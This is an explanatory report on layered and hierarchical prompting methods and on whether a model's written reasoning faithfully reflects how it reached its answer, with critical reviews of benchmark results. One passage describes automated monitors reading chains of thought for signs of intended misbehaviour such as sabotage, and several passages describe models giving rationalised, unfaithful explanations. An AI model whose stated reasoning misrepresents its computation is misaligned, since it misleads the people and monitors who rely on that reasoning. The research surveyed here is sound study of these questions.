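# Layered and Hierarchical Prompting, and Whether a Model's Stated Steps Reflect Its Computation

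## What are layered prompting and faithful reasoning?

Layered prompting means prompting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work through a problem in explicit stages. Each stage has its own sub-question and written result, and some methods add a check before the next stage. In hierarchical prompting, which is one kind of layered prompting, the model first writes a plan and then carries it out.

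Layered prompting is attractive because a reader can inspect and defend every step, but the model may not have used those steps to reach its answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer.

Suppose a shopper buys 4 apples at $3 each and 2 oranges at $5 each. A layered prompt might have the model calculate the cost of the apples ($12), then the cost of the oranges ($10), then the total ($22). Even if the model gets all three right, we can't tell from these answers whether it got $22 by adding $12 and $10.

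### How written steps can serve as memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is a large network of numerical operations arranged in layers. Its input, called the context, is all the text available to it at that moment, including the question, any instructions and what it has written so far. The model passes the context through the layers once and gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. Once "4 × 3 = 12" is in the context, every later pass can use the 12 without computing it again.

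He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, treat a single pass through a model as a circuit of fixed depth. A longer context makes the circuit wider but adds no layers, so it doesn't increase the number of operations that can build on one another. The model gets more depth only by writing a token and feeding it back in, so writing T tokens gives it T passes in sequence. From this they prove that, on tasks that need enough sequential work, replacing the written reasoning with filler reduces any such model's accuracy to what a fixed number of passes could reach. For one of their test problems, multiplying a long string of elements from a mathematical group with sixty members, that accuracy is no better than guessing.

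The theorems concern problems whose length can grow without limit, so they do not imply that a model has to write anything down to price six pieces of fruit. They also do not require the written steps to be faithful, or even readable by a human.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written text as working memory and gives two reasons why a model might reason in it. The model may be unable to do the task otherwise (necessity), or it may tend to think out loud even when it doesn't need to (propensity). For a current model, the shop sum is surely a case of propensity.

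Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, credit the prompting technique to Wei and colleagues, who put worked examples before the question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the text states that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before it gives the answer. Kojima and colleagues then got similar step-by-step answers without examples by adding only the phrase "Let's think step by step". In layered prompting, the prompt also determines how the reasoning is divided into stages.

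A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering, without being prompted to. Developers usually train it to do this by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Reasoning models have become mainstream since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Korbak and colleagues note that the training typically does not supervise the chain of thought directly and shapes it only through its contribution to a well-rewarded final answer. The training therefore favours steps that help produce such an answer, whether or not they describe the model's computation.

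### Two routes from question to answer

When a model answers, its context contains both the question and the steps it has written, and the answer can depend on either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) represents these two routes as P → C → A and P → A, where P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. On the first route, information from the question reaches the answer through the written steps, while on the second it reaches the answer directly and the steps are only commentary. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls much the same two cases "CoT-as-computation" and "CoT-as-rationalisation".

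In the shop sum, a model on the first route reads the $12 and the $10 from its own text and adds them. A model on the second route computes $22 inside the network from the prices and quantities in the question, perhaps before it has written anything. If someone changes the $12 in the model's text to $13 before it gives its total, a model on the first route will answer $23, while one on the second will still answer $22.

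Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, made this precise with small networks that they trained from scratch. The training examples were short chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in an arithmetic where numbers wrap round at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. In stepwise reasoning, the last number depends only on the middle expression. In skip-step reasoning, it depends only on the question. Both fit error-free examples perfectly. The networks learned stepwise reasoning when few of the middle expressions in the training data contained errors, and moved to skip-step reasoning when errors passed a threshold. The networks had three layers and did one kind of sum, so we can probably learn little about commercial models from the threshold itself. But the experiment does show that either kind of reasoning can produce the same text.

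How larger models reach their answers seems to depend a good deal on how hard the question is. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models of modest size on four kinds of two-choice question. For the largest, Gemma 2 9B, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6% but made almost no difference on spotting anachronisms (87.4% against 87.8%). The internal measurements fit this pattern. Using measurements taken before the reasoning began, the researchers could predict the final answer almost perfectly on anachronisms and much less well on deduction.

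The routes are not exclusive, though. A model may not need written steps but still follow them when they are there. On the anachronism questions, deleting the chain of thought changed the answer at most a fifth of the time, but all five models changed their answers in more than half of cases when the researchers substituted a chain containing a mistake.

### Plausibility, justification and faithfulness

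*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

A third property is justification. A step is justified if it is true or follows from what comes before it, whether or not the model used it. Oana-Maria Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warned against confusing faithfulness with justification. A correct argument for an answer is correct regardless of how any model reaches that answer. The shop sum illustrates the four combinations of faithfulness and justification.

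| What the model writes | Answer | Source of the answer | All steps justified? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22 | $22 | The written steps | Yes | Yes |
| 4 × 3 = 12; 2 × 5 = 10; 12 + 10 = 22 | $22 | Straight from the question | Yes | No |
| 4 × 3 = 13; 2 × 5 = 10; 13 + 10 = 23 | $23 | The written steps | No | Yes |
| 4 × 3 = 13; 2 × 5 = 10 | $22 | Straight from the question | No | No |

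The first two rows contain the same text, and a check of whether the steps are true, with a calculator or a second model, will pass both. The same check will fail the third row, even though its text accurately describes how the model went wrong, because the check tests only justification.

Researchers have found real cases like the fourth row. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct 13 to work out the perimeter. A shopper would rather have the fourth row than the third. Cox and colleagues point out that when the written steps for an easy question already contain a mistake, the model can give either the right answer or the answer its steps entail, yet giving the right one counts as unfaithful.

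Plausibility is separate from both. Suppose the model writes that the fruit costs $4 on average and that there are six pieces, making $24. A hurried reader may well accept this, since $4 is halfway between $3 and $5. But the shopper bought more apples than oranges, so the true average is about $3.67. If the model did compute its answer this way, the explanation is plausible and faithful but wrong.

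Jacovi and Goldberg think that even a careful reader cannot judge faithfulness from the text, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing the steps with a human expert's solution does not help either, because the expert's solution reflects what the model should do rather than what it did. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the odd-looking highlights would put them on guard, but the highlights would not describe anything the model did.

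A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the stated reasoning is faithful. Among chains of thought that ended in a correct answer, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts 605 as faithful and 185, nearly a quarter, as unfaithful. Conversely, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that a model's predictions on multi-digit addition became more sensitive to what it had written about carrying digits, without a comparable gain in accuracy. This change had appeared by the second of the three training stages studied.

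The table's last column is a simplification, because faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation approximates what it explains and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or type of input. Barez and colleagues split faithfulness into three requirements: the steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them and not on some hidden motive, and the explanation must disclose every critical cause. They add soundness, which is roughly equivalent to justification as used here, but concede that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. If soundness were required, the $23 answer could not count as faithful.

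Researchers disagree about how much a faithful account can leave out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits an influence is incomplete, and that researchers have been too quick to call it unfaithful. They say that describing computation spread across a whole network in prose always requires some compression. That seems right, but an account that lists several minor influences and omits the decisive one leaves out what most readers wanted to know.

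### Who needs which property

A doctor who asks a model about a diagnosis first needs a justification for the answer. If the medical claims are true and fit the patient, the doctor can act on them regardless of how the model computed the answer. Faithfulness matters more when the doctor relies on the model for the next patient. If the answer came from a feature of the question that the rationale doesn't mention, the doctor can't tell from a sound rationale when the model will fail.

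Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, warn that a correct answer with spurious reasoning erodes a clinician's trust, and that a wrong answer with a persuasive rationale can harm a patient, who often can judge it only by its plausibility. They gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the latest public versions at the time. They then removed the material behind each stated reasoning step from the question, one step at a time, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model had used it.

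An auditor wants to know why a lender refused a particular applicant. *Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes the official interpretations of Regulation B, a US rule on credit, which require the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". This amounts to requiring that the reasons be faithful. A notice that cites a short credit history would break the rule if the lender's system had relied on something else, even if the applicant's history was short and that was a reasonable ground for refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg have a similar worry about a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and takes its explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case.

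Researchers who read chains of thought to learn what a model is doing depend almost entirely on faithfulness, and many seem to assume it. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It classified 21.7% of them as having methods or safety arguments that would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

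A chain of thought can be useful without being a full account of the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want automated monitors to read chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, and a model that writes "Let's sabotage" has revealed such an intention even if it leaves out much of its other reasoning. But when a task does not require thinking out loud, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

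## How do layered and hierarchical prompts divide up a problem?

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that recent models tend to write out steps without being told to. A layered prompt therefore mostly affects where one step stops, what text the model has when it starts the next, and whether anyone checks the result in between. Layered prompting goes back to two methods, least-to-most prompting (2022) and Plan-and-Solve (2023). *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists both under "decomposition", next to methods in which a model explores a tree of possible steps or writes a program for a computer to run.

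### Least-to-most prompting

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) takes the name of its method from educational psychology, where a teacher uses a progressive series of prompts to help a student learn a skill. The researchers wanted models to solve problems harder than the worked examples in the prompt, because ordinary chain-of-thought prompting often failed on them.

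The method has two stages. In the first, the model receives examples of how to break problems down and then the new problem, and it writes a list of sub-questions. In the second, it answers the sub-questions in order, one per call, and answers the original question last. Each prompt includes the earlier sub-questions and their answers.

For arithmetic, the example breakdowns use the template "To answer the question …, we need to know …". With these prompts, the shop problem would take four calls to the model.

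| Call | Prompt, after the worked examples | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop problem | To answer "How much does the shopper pay?", we need to know: "How much do the apples cost?", "How much do the oranges cost?" |
| 2 | The shop problem, then the apples question | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 3 | The shop problem, the apples question and answer, then the oranges question | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| 4 | The shop problem, both questions and answers, then "How much does the shopper pay?" | 12 + 10 = 22 |

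By the fourth call, the model has the $12 and the $10 in its context, but it still has the prices and quantities, and could get $22 from either set of numbers.

In one of the worked examples that Zhou and colleagues wrote, Sandy orders cappuccinos, iced teas, lattes and espressos, and the question is how much change she gets from $20. The sub-questions cover the total and every drink except the lattes. Anyone who added up only the sub-answers would get a total of $14 and give her $6 change. The drinks cost $17, so reaching the right answer, $3, depends on going back to the original order for the lattes.

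Other examples in the same work do encourage the model to build on what it has written. In one task, the model joins the last letters of a list of words. The prompt first shows that "think, machine" gives "ke", then solves "think, machine, learning" by adding "g" to "ke". The equivalent chain-of-thought example collects all three letters from scratch. A model that imitates the least-to-most example will write as though it were reusing the earlier answer, but the full list of words is also in the prompt, so the model could use that instead.

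The method does not check a sub-answer before the next call. Zhou and colleagues report a case where the model was asked what percentage of a city's residents were not of two or more races. The passage gave the mixed-race share as 2.18%, but the model added a figure for a different category and wrote 5.82%. In its next answer, it treated 5.82% as known and subtracted it from 100, getting 94.18% instead of the correct 97.82%. The model very probably used its written step here, since it is hard to see how else it would have arrived at 94.18%.

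The breakdown can also fail. In one example, the model was given a passage about a voyage in 1544 and asked how many cities one man had laid waste to on the way. It produced only one sub-question, which reworded the original. Worked examples don't carry over well between subjects either. Examples of splitting up arithmetic problems are little help with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone has to write new ones.

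A shorter version merges the two stages. Its one worked example begins "Let's break down this problem", lists two sub-questions about Elsa's and Anna's apples, and answers both straight away. The model then does the same for the new problem in a single reply, and a second call serves only to get the final answer.

### Plan-and-Solve

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) used no worked examples in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*. They first examined the errors GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, made on 100 arithmetic problems when prompted with "Let's think step by step". Of its 46 wrong answers, they attributed 27 to misunderstanding the problem, 12 to a missing step and 7 to a calculation error.

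Plan-and-Solve targets the missing steps. Its prompt replaces the old phrase with an instruction to understand the problem first and "devise a plan" for solving it, then tells the model to "carry out the plan and solve the problem step by step". A longer version, PS+, also targets calculation errors. It adds an instruction to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" and reminders to work out intermediate results and calculate carefully.

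The model writes the plan and the solution in one reply. A second call then sends back the question and the whole reply, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the number.

The shop sum comes from *Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to compare prompts. In the paper's version of PS+, the model first lists the prices and quantities. It then writes a three-point plan: find the cost of the apples, find the cost of the oranges, and add the two. Finally, it writes the same three lines of arithmetic that least-to-most prompting produces.

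Wang and colleagues found a plan in 90 of the 100 replies they sampled. So the model usually wrote a plan when asked, but this count doesn't show whether it then followed the plan.

A plan written at the start also can't account for what the model learns later. For example, the model may plan to solve an equation by factoring, then find that it doesn't factor neatly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that systems that simply follow their initial plan may continue with a wrong approach when the work reveals a mistaken assumption.

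### Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought

Huang and colleagues make a similar complaint about Plan-and-Solve. They say that a model that plans once at the start, with little control afterwards, may stray from the plan, skip steps or carry them out inconsistently. They call this "plan–execution drift" and instead have the model plan one step at a time.

The prompt requires the model to "reason hierarchically" by alternating between two kinds of block, each opened by its own marker. Instruction blocks are for "planning what to do next", and execution blocks are for "executing that plan". The model must begin with an instruction, number the steps and keep strictly to the format, but it can choose the number of stages. Huang and colleagues give four stages for the shop sum.

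| Stage | Instruction | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the cost of the apples | 4 × $3 = $12 |
| 2 | Find the cost of the oranges | 2 × $5 = $10 |
| 3 | Add the two subtotals | $12 + $10 = $22 |
| 4 | State the final answer | The total is $22 |

They also tried a looser prompt that keeps the two kinds of block but drops the strict numbered format. In their example, the same sum takes only two stages, with both fruit costs in the first. So we can't infer much from the number of layers about how many operations the problem needs.

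Huang and colleagues describe each instruction as a bottleneck. Before each execution, the model has to compress its progress into a short statement of what to do next, and they think this filters out clutter. It may well do so for the text that the model writes. But the model can still read the question and all the earlier blocks, which stay in its context, so an execution block can draw on a number that isn't in the instruction above it.

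They also say that each instruction depends on the result of carrying out the previous one, so the plan can adapt. The shop sum is too simple to show this, because "Find the cost of the oranges" is the right second instruction whatever the apples cost. The equation that won't factor is a better example, since the model could respond with an instruction to try another method.

Only the wording of the prompt enforces the format, and models sometimes drop it, particularly small ones. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured a related problem in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in an environment such as a website or a code repository. The model wrote a plan, and the researchers placed it in the prompt of an agent that chose its actions one at a time. They checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing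 for extra actions in between. Depending on the model, it did so in 12% to 45% of runs on three sets of tasks and in 42% to 68% on a fourth. Agents generally followed longer plans less often.

This is a strict test, because one missed step counts as a failure, and an agent that learns something new may be right to abandon its plan. Still, it suggests that a plan in the prompt often constrains the agent only loosely. Oota and colleagues instead had software run the stages, which guaranteed their order.

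### Layer-of-Thoughts

In *Layer-of-Thoughts Prompting (LoT)*, Fungwacharakorn, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use layers as a series of filters to pick the relevant documents out of a large collection.

A "thought" in this method is a unit of work with inputs and an output. Each layer has one layer thought, which manages the step, and usually several option thoughts, each of which applies one criterion.

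1. The user decides on the conceptual steps, and each step becomes a layer.
2. The layer thought takes what the previous layer passed on and has the model suggest criteria for this step.
3. An option thought for each criterion scores the candidate documents, either with another call to the model or by a calculation.
4. The layer thought combines the scores under a set rule and passes the surviving documents to the next layer. If the result is unsuitable, for instance because nothing survived, the model can revise the criteria and try again.

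The choice of rule strongly affects which documents survive a layer. Suppose a layer has four yes-or-no criteria, and document A passes three of them, B passes two and C passes one. The rule "all" keeps none of the documents, and "at-least-2" keeps A and B. "Max-count", which keeps whichever documents pass the most criteria, keeps only A.

Another rule, "max-weight", keeps the documents with the highest value of Σ wₜρ(d,t), where ρ(d,t) is document d's score on criterion t, wₜ is that criterion's weight, and the sum runs over all the criteria in the layer. If the one criterion that C passes has a weight of 5 and the other three have a weight of 1, C scores 5, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so the rule keeps C.

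The model can also sort the criteria in a layer into priority levels, which the layer applies from strongest to weakest. A document eliminated at a stronger level can't make up for it by doing well at a weaker one. The idea comes from constraint hierarchies, a technique in which some constraints are compulsory and others are preferences of decreasing strength. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues observe that several layers work the same way as one layer with all their levels placed end to end. The layers therefore group the criteria into steps that mean something to a person, without adding to what the filters can do.

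In the main example, the task is to find the articles of Japan's Civil Code that are relevant to a question from the Japanese bar exam. In the first layer, the model suggests keywords, and an article must contain at least one of them. In the second, the model suggests conditions on an article's meaning, ordered from general to specific, and the layer keeps the articles that meet the most conditions. In the last layer, the model sees the exam question again and must confirm that each remaining article would help to answer it.

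The record of which criteria an article passed then serves as the explanation for including it. This record accurately shows how the article got through the filters, because an article that fails the keyword layer never reaches the last one. But it doesn't explain how the model determined that an article met a condition on meaning, or why its final answer was yes.

### Layered Chain-of-Thought

Sanwal (2025), in *Layered Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, adds a check on the content of each step. The method is a loop with five parts:

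- **Sub-problem identification:** the model or the user splits the question into smaller ones.
- **Partial reasoning:** the model reasons about one of them.
- **Verification:** an outside source, such as a database or a human expert, tests the partial result.
- **Refinement:** the model revises the result if the check turned up an error or a gap.
- **Progression:** the model moves on to the next layer.

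A single model can do all the reasoning, or the developer can give the checking to a separate one.

Sanwal illustrates the method with a patient who has had a fever, a sore throat and fatigue for eight days and asks whether to see a doctor. In the ordinary chain of thought, the model writes that these symptoms often suggest a common viral infection. It recommends rest and fluids, and seeing a doctor if the symptoms last more than ten days.

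In the layered version, the first layer covers the patient's profile and symptoms, and the system consults a local health database, which shows high rates of strep throat. The second layer covers risk. The model generates a guideline that older people and those with weak immune systems should get advice at once, and the system compares it with the patient's information. The final advice is to see a doctor, especially if the patient is at risk, because strep is common locally.

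The outside check adds a fact about the patient's area that was not in the question, so the model could not have found it by rereading its first answer. That answer also contained no obviously false step. Such symptoms often do come from a virus, and a checker that only tested whether each sentence was true might have passed the whole answer. The layered version does better because its first layer brings up local infections, which can then be checked against the database. If that layer had left them out, the check might have found nothing wrong.

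Sanwal lists "faithfulness" among the benefits of the method, and explains it as the ability to confirm or refute each partial step before the model builds on it. In this report's terms, that is justification. The database can be used to confirm that strep is common in the area, but not that the model recommended a doctor for that reason, since eight days of fever might have been enough to prompt the recommendation.

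The method also leaves several decisions to developers. AI Engineer's *Layered CoT*, notes on Sanwal's talk at a 2025 conference, points out that he did not specify when to accept a step, how to correct a rejected one, how many times to retry or when to stop. He also does not say whether a rejected step stays in the context. He says in the talk that verification allows only accurate information to influence later reasoning, but the model can still read a rejected step if it stays in the context.

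### Who chooses, what each layer sees, and what happens in between

| Method | Who chooses the layers? | What can each layer see? | What must happen before the next layer begins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | The model, imitating examples that a person wrote | In arithmetic, the whole problem and all earlier answers | The model answers the current sub-question |
| Plan-and-Solve | The model, in one plan at the start | The question, the plan and all earlier steps | The model finishes writing the step |
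| Layer-of-Thoughts | The user; the model suggests criteria within each layer | The documents that earlier layers passed on, and in the last layer of the legal example the question again | Documents pass the layer's rule, or the model revises the criteria |
| Layered Chain-of-Thought | The model or the user | Earlier checked results and outside data; Sanwal gives no exact rule | An outside check accepts the step, if necessary after revision |
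| Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought | The model, one stage at a time | The question and all earlier blocks | The model finishes the execution block |

In practice, the developer usually chooses the sub-tasks. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) collected about 57,600 prompts from code shared on GitHub and used a language model to label the techniques in them. Prompts that spelled out the sub-tasks made up 10.34% of all the technique uses it found, while prompts that left the breakdown to the model made up 0.56%. That is a large gap, about eighteen to one, although the collection leaves out companies' private code and records each prompt separately, so it probably misses many systems in which software passes results from one prompt to the next.

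Who chooses the steps affects what a reader can learn about the model from them. If a developer's prompt requires the cost of the apples, the model will normally give it, whether or not it needs that number to find the total. When the prompt leaves the steps open, the model at least determines which ones it writes.

In the arithmetic versions of least-to-most prompting, and in Plan-and-Solve and Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought, the original question stays in the context until the model answers, so the model could work from the question without relying on its written steps. Factored decomposition has the model answer each sub-question in a separate context that leaves out the original question.

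Only Layer-of-Thoughts and Layered Chain-of-Thought set a real condition for moving to the next layer, and neither condition tests whether the model will use what it has just written. In the shop sum, a calculator could check both subtotals, and the model could still work out the total directly from the question. To rule that out, a developer would have to have software, rather than the model, add the written subtotals.

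## Do layered prompts produce better answers and sounder steps?

Huang and colleagues tested Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought on 13 open models and five sets of mathematics problems. Eight of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The other five are reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled by training existing small models on text from its much larger model R1. A response counted as correct if it gave the right final answer in a marked box.

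Accuracy averaged 6.2 percentage points higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and responses were 13.9% shorter. The table shows the average accuracy of seven of the models over the five benchmarks, in per cent. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | "Answer directly" | "Reason step by step" | Plan-and-Solve | Hierarchical, loose format | Hierarchical, strict format |
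|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.3 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.7 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 52.8 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 56.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 41.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31.6 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 32.3 | 34.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.5 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 | 46.2 | 46.2 |

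The strict hierarchical prompt scored highest or tied for highest on all seven models, but the size of its lead depends on which prompt it is compared with. The four distilled models did worse when told to reason step by step than when told to answer directly, probably because they reason at length whatever the prompt. On these four, the strict prompt leads the step-by-step prompt by an average of 5.6 points and the direct prompt by about 3.5. Plan-and-Solve did better than the direct prompt on two of them and worse on the other two, so these results give little evidence that a single plan at the start helps a reasoning model.

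On AMC, a set of competition problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 34.9% with Huang and colleagues' prompt and 38.6% with the direct prompt. Their claim that their prompt does best on all five benchmarks is therefore not quite right.

Some of the largest gains were also measured on very few problems. AIME24, a harder competition set, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Qwen3-14B rose from 3.3% to 23.3% on it, or from one problem to seven. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score varied between runs by about 6.3 points on AIME24 but only 0.3 on MATH500, which has 500 problems. A gain of one or two AIME24 problems is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a gain that appears across many models.

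### Were the longer responses cut off?

A bigger worry is that all the scores are low. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-14B 79.3% on AIME24 with long reasoning and 31.7% without it. The hierarchical prompt's 23.3% is below both. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model built for long reasoning, has a baseline score of 0% on the same problems.

A limit on output length could explain this. If the software stops a model before it has written its boxed answer, the response counts as wrong however good the reasoning was. Under such a limit, a prompt that shortens responses will raise accuracy simply because more of them finish. Qwen's developers allowed up to 38,912 tokens for each AIME problem. Huang and colleagues do not state what limit they used.

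A limit on response length can greatly lower a model's score. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 42.6% on AIME25 with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, which cut off 55.7% of its responses. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, it scored 68.5%, and only 1.2% of its responses were cut off.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran one of Huang and colleagues' models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the same five benchmarks with two much tighter limits.

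| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues, 3,000 tokens | Huang and colleagues, strict hierarchical prompt | Liu and colleagues, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AMC | 26.2 | 45.8 | 68.4 |
| MATH500 | 60.1 | 77.2 | 88.1 |
| Minerva | 23.0 | 32.4 | 35.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 23.1 | 35.0 | 47.7 |
| Average | 28.5 | 41.4 | 54.7 |

The hierarchical prompt scores between the other two on every benchmark, which is what we would expect if Huang and colleagues had set the limit at a few thousand tokens. Raising the limit from 3,000 to 8,000 tokens added 26 points to the average score, while switching from the step-by-step prompt to the hierarchical one added less than 5.

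This evidence is circumstantial, and other settings may have lowered the scores too. Finishing sooner also can't explain much of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's gain. That model has no separate thinking mode, and the hierarchical prompt barely shortened its responses, yet its average rose from 54.2% to 56.8%. The gain seems fragile, though, because the looser version of the prompt lowered the same model's average to 52.8%.

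If there was a tight limit, the 13.9% figure is also unreliable. A response that was cut off counts as shorter than it would have been, so the true saving could be larger. A developer who has to cap output to control costs might still want the hierarchical prompt, since it produces more right answers within that cap. Testing whether the prompt improves the reasoning itself would require repeating the experiment with a limit high enough for nearly every response to finish.

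### The 100% scores

Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy reached 100% on AMC and MATH500 when models strictly followed the hierarchical format, with responses up to 75.4% shorter. They take this as a sign that unstructured prompts leave much of a model's reasoning ability unused.

The figure covers only responses that kept the format, which required a boxed final answer. This excludes every response that hit the length limit, and probably many of the hard problems. If a model keeps the format on only 30 of 100 problems, all easy ones it would have solved with any prompt, it will score 100% on those 30 even if the format had no effect.

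Two findings give good reason to suspect this kind of selection. Huang and colleagues excluded AIME24 from their analysis after some models produced no usable set of correctly formatted responses, which they attributed to the difficulty of the problems. Liu and colleagues found that on MATH problems, the wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, averaged 8,206 characters and its correct answers 4,965, and they suggest that harder questions need longer responses. A fairer comparison would take the problems on which the model kept the format and check how often it solves them with a plain prompt.

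Huang and colleagues call the hierarchical traces "interpretable" and "auditable", but they measured only final answers and length. They did not check whether the steps were sound or whether the models used them.

### Layered Chain-of-Thought and Layer-of-Thoughts

Sanwal offers much less evidence for Layered Chain-of-Thought. He wrote three scenarios himself, including both the ordinary and the layered outputs. Besides the medical scenario, there is one in which a user asks whether to invest $10,000 in a solar-panel company, and another in which a software team spread across time zones asks how to organise its work. In the investment scenario, the ordinary answer recommends going ahead because demand for solar panels is rising. The layered version includes a check of a financial database, which shows that the company's patent is still pending, and advises caution.

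The layered answer is better, but only the layered version had the database. A single prompt that included the patent's status might have led to the same advice. Sanwal would have had to give both versions the same facts to separate the effect of the layers from that of the extra information.

He also presents a chart "tested over 1000 tasks", in which the layered method has a lower error rate than the ordinary one at a given level of explanation quality. He does not describe the tasks, name the models or explain how he measured quality, so the chart is weak evidence.

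Fungwacharakorn and colleagues took proper measurements of Layer-of-Thoughts, mainly by testing it on searches of Japan's Civil Code. Precision (P) is the share of retrieved articles that are relevant, and recall (R) is the share of relevant articles retrieved. The overall score is the average over the questions of F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), which gives more weight to recall.

| System | Precision | Recall | F2 |
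|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, then meaning, then final confirmation | 0.838 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| Keywords, then final confirmation | 0.546 | 0.853 | 0.563 |
| Final confirmation only | 0.432 | 0.885 | 0.449 |
| Best system in the 2024 competition on this task | 0.709 | 0.870 | 0.807 |

The two extra layers nearly doubled precision and lowered recall by about 5 points. Without the layer on meaning, the model could accept far too many articles, in one extreme case up to 400 when only two were relevant.

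This shows that the additional filters help, but not that they have to be in layers. Removing a layer also removed its criteria, and a single layer with several priority levels could have applied the same criteria.

Their second test was much smaller. The system had to pick ten sentences from each of 15 German court decisions and find those that clarified a particular traffic rule. Recall was 0.966, against 0.862 for a chain-of-thought prompt. Those figures correspond to 28 and 25 sentences out of 29, a difference of three.

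### Checking each step

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) gives another example of a correct answer after faulty steps. In the problem, a man buys 12 concert tickets at $40 each and gets 5% off each ticket after the tenth. The solution first works out what somebody else paid. It then gives the discount as $2 a ticket, changes this to $0.02, and calculates $480 − 2 × $2 as $478. It ends with the correct total, $476.

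The 2024 experiments used Falcon-40B, an open model that was strong for its time, both to write solutions and to check them. For each problem it wrote 40 chains of thought, and then it judged every step on three criteria:

- **Relevance:** does the step help to answer the question?
- **Mathematical accuracy:** are the calculations right? The model extracted the formulas and ordinary software computed them.
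- **Logical consistency:** does the step contradict an earlier one?

A fourth score measured how predictable the step's wording was to the model. The researchers combined the scores and took the answer from the highest-scoring chain.

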